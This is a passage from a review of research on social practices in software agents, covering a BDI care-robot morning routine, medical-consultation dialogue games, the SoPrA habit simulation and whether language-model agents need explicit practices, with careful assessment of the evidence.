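To follow the routine, the robot needs a way of stepping back from its ordinary goals. Cranefield and Dignum call this meta-deliberation, and they write it as a set of Jason plans:

1. The robot looks for practices whose context conditions all hold and which it hasn't completed. If its current practice is still among them, it keeps it. Otherwise it takes the first on the list.
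2. When it adopts a practice, it suspends any intentions of its own that aim at the same results, such as waking the patient. It also adds a temporary plan that suspends any such intention that comes up later. Otherwise it might open the curtains for the practice and shake the patient for its own goal.
3. It activates the landmarks that nothing has to precede. If it has an action to perform, it searches its library for a plan that both reaches the landmark and includes that action. If there is no such plan, it just performs the action.
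4. Every half second it repeats the check in step 1 and looks at whether it has reached any active landmark. If so, it marks its own suspended intention as achieved and activates whichever landmarks can now follow.

If the context conditions stop holding, the robot is supposed to drop the practice and go back to its suspended intentions.

The search in step 3 matters because a practice seldom specifies everything. The morning routine lists making pod coffee as the robot's action, but its landmark is that the coffee is served. A robot that performed only the listed action would leave the cup in the machine. The search instead finds the robot's existing plan for serving coffee, which is to get the coffee made and then serve it. It then looks inside the first step, finds that one way to make coffee uses a pod, and records that route through the plans. For waking the patient, the same search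 takes the robot straight to the curtains, which are third on its own list. The planner in the block experiment could have worked out the missing step from its description of actions and effects, but a BDI agent can't, so it depends on a programmer having already written a suitable plan.

Cranefield and Dignum also wrote a metainterpreter, a Jason program that interprets other Jason programs, to make the robot keep to the chosen route. It handles actions that take time and actions that two agents perform together. For example, when the robot starts reading the newspaper, it gives the patient 20 time units to join in, and if he does, it continues until he stops. The working implementation shows that a programmer can add social practices to a BDI agent while keeping its goals and plans.

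### Where the routine is brittle

The program covers a practice's context, landmarks and their purposes, but not the norms, values or counts-as rules that Dignum also includes. The robot follows one practice at a time, and Cranefield and Dignum allow only one action per landmark. They supply the morning routine ready-made and do not consider how a robot might learn it.

The routine also repeats a mistake that Frank and Virginia Dignum had criticised in the tanker fire. Its context conditions are that the patient is at home, that it is still early enough, and that there are pills, a newspaper subscription, a pod machine and coffee pods. But coffee pods are a precondition for only one way of making coffee. A robot that has run out of pods therefore no longer recognises the morning routine. It falls back on its own plans, talking to the patient and then shaking him awake, even though it could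 have opened the curtains and made instant coffee. A programmer can easily move the condition, but must first notice that it is in the wrong place.

The program has no step for reminding the patient to take his pills, which is a more serious matter for a care robot. Taking them is the patient's action, so the robot only watches for the result. The simulated patient always takes his pills once he is awake, but a real one might forget. The robot would then not start on the newspaper, because the pills have to come first, and it would keep its goal of stimulating him suspended until the time for the routine ran out.

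The search for plans also has gaps. The robot checks whether the main plan is applicable but not whether the plans inside it are, because it can't know what conditions will hold when it reaches them. Cranefield and Dignum also point out that a plan for one landmark may include a step already accomplished by an earlier landmark. The robot should then skip that step, but they had not yet worked out how.

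### The patient's moods

Cranefield and Dignum ran the program with and without the practice. With it, the patient stayed in a good mood and read for twice as long. The doubling comes from two numbers that they wrote into the patient's program. They acknowledge that they designed the scenario to turn out better when the robot follows the practice, and they treat the test as a check that their code works.

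Moving the curtains to the top of the robot's list could produce much of the same improvement. Cranefield and Dignum reasonably reply that adjusting each plan separately doesn't coordinate the plans or adapt them to circumstances, as when the patient wants to get up at a particular time because his family is visiting. Their simulation has only one kind of morning, though, so it can't show this advantage. They also expect practices to make agents more scalable and robust, but admit that both are hard to evaluate directly. They think a fair comparison would need programmers with the same background and information to build agents for complex scenarios with and without practices, while someone measures how long the work takes. They leave such comparisons to future work.

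The care-robot study doesn't report deliberation times, so the only evidence for greater efficiency comes from the block experiment. That evidence may not apply to BDI agents, because they mostly choose among ready-made plans and so have less searching to avoid. Searching the plan library also takes time.

Neither study had human participants, and neither seems to have led to a published replication or a controlled trial with people. Dignum and Alessandro Saffiotti of Örebro University later tried the idea on a Pepper robot in a small project. The project's aim, according to AI4Europe, a European platform for AI research, was to explore the practical obstacles in a simple scenario. AI4Europe's description includes no results from users. It is therefore still unknown whether people get on better with a robot that follows a social practice.

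## Uses in dialogue, robotics, social simulation and language-model agents

Medical consultations suit Dignum's model well. They follow a familiar order, from greeting to treatment, and patients disclose more and follow their treatment more closely when the doctor communicates well. Since 2015, Dignum has worked with Agnese Augello and Manuel Gentile of the National Research Council of Italy on games that train medical students to conduct consultations.

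### Training doctors to talk to patients

One dialogue application of social practices started from Communicate!, an existing game in which a student plays the doctor and picks each line from a menu. An author writes the conversation in advance as trees of statements and replies, and each choice changes the virtual patient's scores for emotions such as happiness, anger and contempt. In one scenario, the patient learns that the unfamiliar doctor is still in training. A patient who already feels contempt becomes angry, but a happy one is only surprised.

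In the scripted game, the author has to write out each of the patient's reactions. Augello and colleagues wanted to explain these reactions through the social practice instead, as when the patient takes a missing introduction as disrespect. They also wanted students to be able to swap roles, so the program has to play the doctor as well. Their description of a consultation lists kinds of speech act, such as asking, confirming and instructing, because nobody could list every possible sentence. It also includes conditions under which the doctor can leave the practice, for example if a colleague knows more about the complaint or if the patient is disrespectful.

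The 2015 work did not include the program that produces the sentences. A year later, *Dialogues as Social Practices for Serious Games*, by Augello, Gentile and colleagues, described a chatbot that does this. The practice divides the consultation into five phases: welcome, presentation, data gathering, symptom description and therapy. Question-and-answer rules handle the exchanges within each phase. The designer writes these rules in S-AIML, an extension of a markup language that pairs sentence patterns with replies, and labels each rule with its practice and activity. The program activates only the rules that fit the current situation.

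When the player tells the patient to have a CAT scan, an ordinary chatbot's rule for that sentence has to check who is speaking. If the speaker is a relative, the patient is annoyed and asks who gave them a medical degree, but if it is the family doctor, the patient becomes afraid and asks whether it could be serious. In S-AIML, the rule belongs to the practice of consulting an unknown doctor, so the program has already identified the speaker and the rule only checks whether trust is low. If it is, the patient becomes afraid and asks why the scan is necessary, and the patient's trust in the doctor falls by three points. The practice label is a context condition and the trust check is a precondition, the separation that Frank and Virginia Dignum proposed for the tanker fire.

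Augello and colleagues say that this reduces the number of rules that can match a sentence and simplifies deliberation, but they give no counts or timings. If the program misjudges the practice, the right reply is inactive. They left an evaluation with learners to future work, and no trial seems to have followed, so it is unknown whether students learn more from this patient than from the scripted one in Communicate!. The two games could be compared directly on the same scenario. *Social Agents for Learning in Virtual Environments*, by Augello, Gentile and Dignum, describes the wider architecture they used for the medical game.

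A later prototype kept the menus but made the agent more flexible. In *Socially Aware Interactions*, Lobo, Rato and colleagues (2022) split the conversation into frames, each containing a small dialogue tree, and the agent activates the frame that best fits the social context. The agent can play either doctor or patient. Scenario authors edit the dialogues in Twine, a common tool for interactive stories, according to AI4Europe's *Socially Aware Interactions* project page. A teacher who can't program could therefore still write a scenario. Lobo and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and leave free typing for later work.

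The approach has also been used outside medicine. *Social Agents for L2 Learning* (2019) describes a redesign of VIRGIL2, a game that teaches a second language to immigrants who can read little or not at all. The redesign places the game's exercises in a virtual supermarket, where the player talks to a guide and other characters according to the practices of shopping. The redesign alone is not evidence that players learn more of the language.

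### A robot's role as its identity

In robotics, the work is mostly a proposal. *On the Pertinence of Social Practices for Social Robotics* (Clodic, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, 2018) addresses the difficulty of computing suitable behaviour when the physical, social and cognitive context all matter. It proposes that a robot should get its social identity from its role in a practice. By identifying the practice, the robot could determine its own role, the roles of the people present and the interactions that go with those roles.

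Defining an agent's identity by its current role is simpler than the 2014 design, in which identity came from groups such as a family or a profession. A robot can act as a waiter when someone is getting coffee without belonging to any such group. But people carry their identities from one practice to the next. A doctor visiting a friend in hospital is there as a friend, yet people will turn to her if somebody collapses. A robot that identified people only by their current roles would not recognise her as a doctor.

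Clodic and colleagues offer a way to organise a robot's social knowledge, but that is not evidence that people find the resulting robot easier to deal with.

*Robot Rulez!?*, a philosophical paper on robots and social practices, distinguishes loose practices from rigid ones and warns that even robots that work as intended could make loose practices too rigid. This criticism applies to Dignum's school-run example, though it is not directed at him. A family that depends on a robot may start to organise its mornings around what the robot recognises. The paper also asks whether people would have to recognise robots as partners in a practice, which a description of roles doesn't settle.

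Dignum's model allows a practice to vary from one morning to the next, because a plan pattern leaves freedom within each phase. It handles slow change less well, because the description of the practice stays fixed.

### Simulating how people behave

Rijk Mercuur, Virginia Dignum and Catholijn Jonker use social practices to explain how populations behave, for example why so many commuters keep driving. In a simulation, an agent that drives to work out of habit, against its own values, is a success if real commuters do the same. A robot's designer, by contrast, would want to keep the robot from acting on a bad habit.

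In Mercuur and colleagues' model, SoPrA (short for Social Practice Agent), each agent has its own view of an activity and a separate view of what others think. They explain it with a couple, Bob and Alice. Bob usually drives the children to school and then drives to work. He has recently come to value the environment more, but he doesn't reflect on his habit when he is at home with the children. One rainy day when the children are away, Alice asks him to take the train with her, and he agrees.

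The example brings together the model's three main ideas:

- Behaviour is routine. Parts of the context, such as being at home with the children, trigger Bob's habit of driving. With the children away, he has no habit for the situation, so he considers his values and chooses the train.
- Behaviour is social. Alice believes that people who drive usually value comfort, and that cycling in the rain is uncomfortable. She uses what she believes about drivers in general to predict what Bob will accept.
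- Behaviour is interconnected. Alice knows that people who drive their children to school usually drive on to work. Without the first trip, she expects Bob to reconsider the second.

Some evidence supports each idea. Mercuur and colleagues cite a meta-study in which habit predicted car use better than attitudes, norms or values did. They also cite interviews in which people said they drove to work because they could combine the trip with the school run. However, habit and deliberation are less separate than Bob's story suggests. In another meta-analysis they cite, habits affected the link between intentions and actions in 8 of 21 studies.

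SoPrA includes only actions, meanings and physical things as elements of a practice. It leaves out competences, norms, affordances and plans, which Mercuur and colleagues consider useful but unnecessary for showing the three ideas. They implemented the model in NetLogo, a simulation program, and in Protégé, an editor for structured knowledge, and checked that both versions matched their design. They left validation to later work, so they did not test whether the model helps to explain real behaviour. Bob and Alice are invented, so their story shows that SoPrA can represent such a morning but is not evidence of how often real commuters switch to the train.

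Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2020), in *Integrating Social Practice Theory in Agent-Based Models*, asked whether existing models could already do this. They drew up requirements from sociology, psychology and agent research and used them to assess 11 models, including BDI, BOID and the Consumat, a model of consumers who may repeat or imitate behaviour. None fully captured any of the three ideas. The Consumat can repeat past behaviour, for instance, but the models do not support habits that depend on context. Models with norms can represent that most people work, but not an agent that believes work promotes productivity and infers that most others believe so too.

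In one of the review's examples, a colleague uses this inference when she enters an office, sees someone reading and decides to wait until the 10.30 coffee break to talk. She believes that reading is a kind of work, that work promotes productivity and that the person reading thinks so too. A rule against interrupting people could produce the same behaviour, but it would not explain her reasoning.

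Mercuur and colleagues identify a real gap in their review, but they chose the requirements themselves and were developing a model to meet them. The review doesn't show that a model meeting every requirement would predict or explain behaviour better than one meeting a few. They don't claim that such a model would provide a general theory of human behaviour, and they acknowledge that the limits of social practice theory are still in dispute.

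Mercuur's doctoral thesis, *Simulating Human Routines* (2021), uses the author's earlier simulation to show what habits can add. The simulation compared ways of getting people to eat less meat, including new restaurants, longer menus and a vegetarian week. A vegetarian week at a place the agents already knew led them to break their meat-eating habit, and the new habit spread to their households by influencing what they ate at home. But these agents had only the habitual side of a practice, not the social and interconnected sides, and Mercuur set out to add them in the thesis. The result therefore supports including habits in a simulation but does not test the fuller idea of a practice.

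Mercuur and colleagues also used the framework to compare the theory that an old habit fades when it is broken with the theory that it persists while a new one grows beside it. Their simulation suggests that the theories make different predictions when people have several alternatives to driving, such as cycling and taking the train, instead of one. This is probably because people who divide their trips between two alternatives build up each new habit more slowly. If the habit of driving persists, it may stay the strongest of the three, but if it fades, either alternative can overtake it. The simulation doesn't show which theory is true, but psychologists could test them by studying people who have several alternatives.

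Many modellers would object that such agents are too complicated. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move when too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. Even fairly tolerant households end up in segregated neighbourhoods, and the model makes it easy to see why. Mercuur accepts that simple models are easier to run and understand, but replies that they leave too many explanations open. Schelling's model doesn't explain where tolerance comes from or how it interacts with habits and imitation. Evidence about how people think can rule out some of the explanations that fit the same outcome. Mercuur's reply is good only when the modeller has such evidence, because otherwise the extra parts of a practice give the modeller more ways to fit the outcome.

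Another objection comes from sociology. Reckwitz holds that a practice is collective and more than the sum of what individuals have in their heads, whereas SoPrA represents it through the beliefs of individual agents. Mercuur and colleagues reply that a simulation of agents has to connect individuals with the group. Mercuur illustrates this connection with e-sports, where players follow a shared view of which moves are strong. They copy those moves or find ways to counter them, which changes the shared view. The 2018 version of SoPrA represents both individual and shared views but not this process of change, so it only partly resolves the objection.

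### Do language-model agents need explicit practices?

Language models have weakened one argument for using social practices in dialogue. Dignum and Bex, in *Creating Dialogues using Argumentation and Social Practices*, proposed practices as a source of knowledge for chatbots partly because most domains had no huge collections of dialogue to learn from. A language model can draw on general text instead. It can also recognize a request for a CAT scan in many wordings, while an S-AIML designer has to write patterns that anticipate them.

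*Agentifying Agentic AI* is Dignum and Dignum's most direct response to language-model agents, and it never mentions social practices. Besides explicit goals, norms and roles, it calls for formal communication, joint planning, negotiation, trust and models of what others believe. In one example, a person who wants to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the information, since asking the visitor and giving the reason would be awkward. Formal agent languages have separate message types for requesting information an agent already has and for asking it to find out, while a request in ordinary language may leave the difference unclear.

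Dignum and Dignum suggest building a traditional agent first and using a language model for specific parts of the work, such as the practical details of a complex action. The traditional agent then checks whether the action had the expected result. This check would detect, for example, that the model had booked an appointment with the wrong person because it couldn't get one with the right person.

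Norms and roles now serve some of the purposes that social practices served in the earlier papers. Norms create expectations that simplify an interaction. A person who meets a doctor in a hospital can assume that the meeting is about an illness and anticipate the questions. Roles also have limits that depend on the setting, so a manager can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the manager's home. However, there is no longer a single description that ties these expectations, roles and actions together.

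The Dignums want to make social structure explicit because training data records what people did but rarely the social context. People seldom break norms, and they do so in many different ways, so a model has few examples of each exception. The data also comes mainly from Western societies. A defender of language models can answer that novels, court reports and advice columns are full of people explaining why they broke a rule. The Dignums support their view with examples of what models get wrong, which can become outdated quickly, and they give no failure rates.

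Like Dignum and his colleagues in 2014, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) want social knowledge to shape an agent's reasoning from the beginning, but in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* they start from the agent's role. A label such as "caregiver" is too vague to guide behaviour, so they expand it into a persona description with traits, values, responsibilities and boundaries. The description has a stable core that keeps the agent consistent and a changing part that records its current priorities and relationships. The language model interprets the description, while other components track memory, norms and commitments.

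Gürcan and Challenger compare personas with role labels, norm rules, institutional roles and models of relationships, but not with social practices. A persona can specify that an agent is a considerate hospital doctor, but when someone knocks, the agent still has to work out whether this is a consultation or an emergency, and what the visitor expects. The changing part of Gürcan and Challenger's persona includes the agent's interpretation of the situation, which a description of a social practice could supply.

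An explicit social practice also has the advantages and drawbacks of other explicit knowledge. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older systems that stored knowledge as facts and rules. People can inspect and edit explicit knowledge, but collecting it is slow, and the system fails when a case falls outside its rules. A language model has much broader knowledge, but telling it a correction does not change it permanently. A designer can put the corrected fact in the prompt, where it works for that session, or retrain the model, which is much more expensive.

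For Fred's family, this suggests that a designer doesn't have to tell a language model that children take bags to school, but someone does have to tell it which neighbour can drive them or that the birthday child sits in front. A short written practice could supply these local facts each morning, and the parents could correct it when the routine changed. They could also compare the agent's behaviour with it. This would reduce the work of describing a practice, though someone would still have to notice the habits that the family takes for granted.

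None of these three papers measures how well current models follow social context or whether a written practice improves their behaviour. Gürcan and Challenger describe research on social agents as largely in a "pre-benchmark stage", with too many special prompts and single demonstrations. This is somewhat overstated, since they cite AgentSense, a 2025 benchmark of social intelligence in language agents. They propose a suitable kind of experiment, comparing agents given full persona descriptions with agents given only role labels.

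Researchers could test practices in the same way, by giving one language model the same request in different settings. For example, advice to have a scan could come from a relative, a family doctor or an unknown doctor. The model would get no extra information, a plain paragraph about the setting, or a full description of the practice. The plain paragraph is an important comparison because any relevant information might help. If it worked as well as the full description, the formal structure would add little to the model's behaviour, although the family or hospital might still want it to check what the agent had done.
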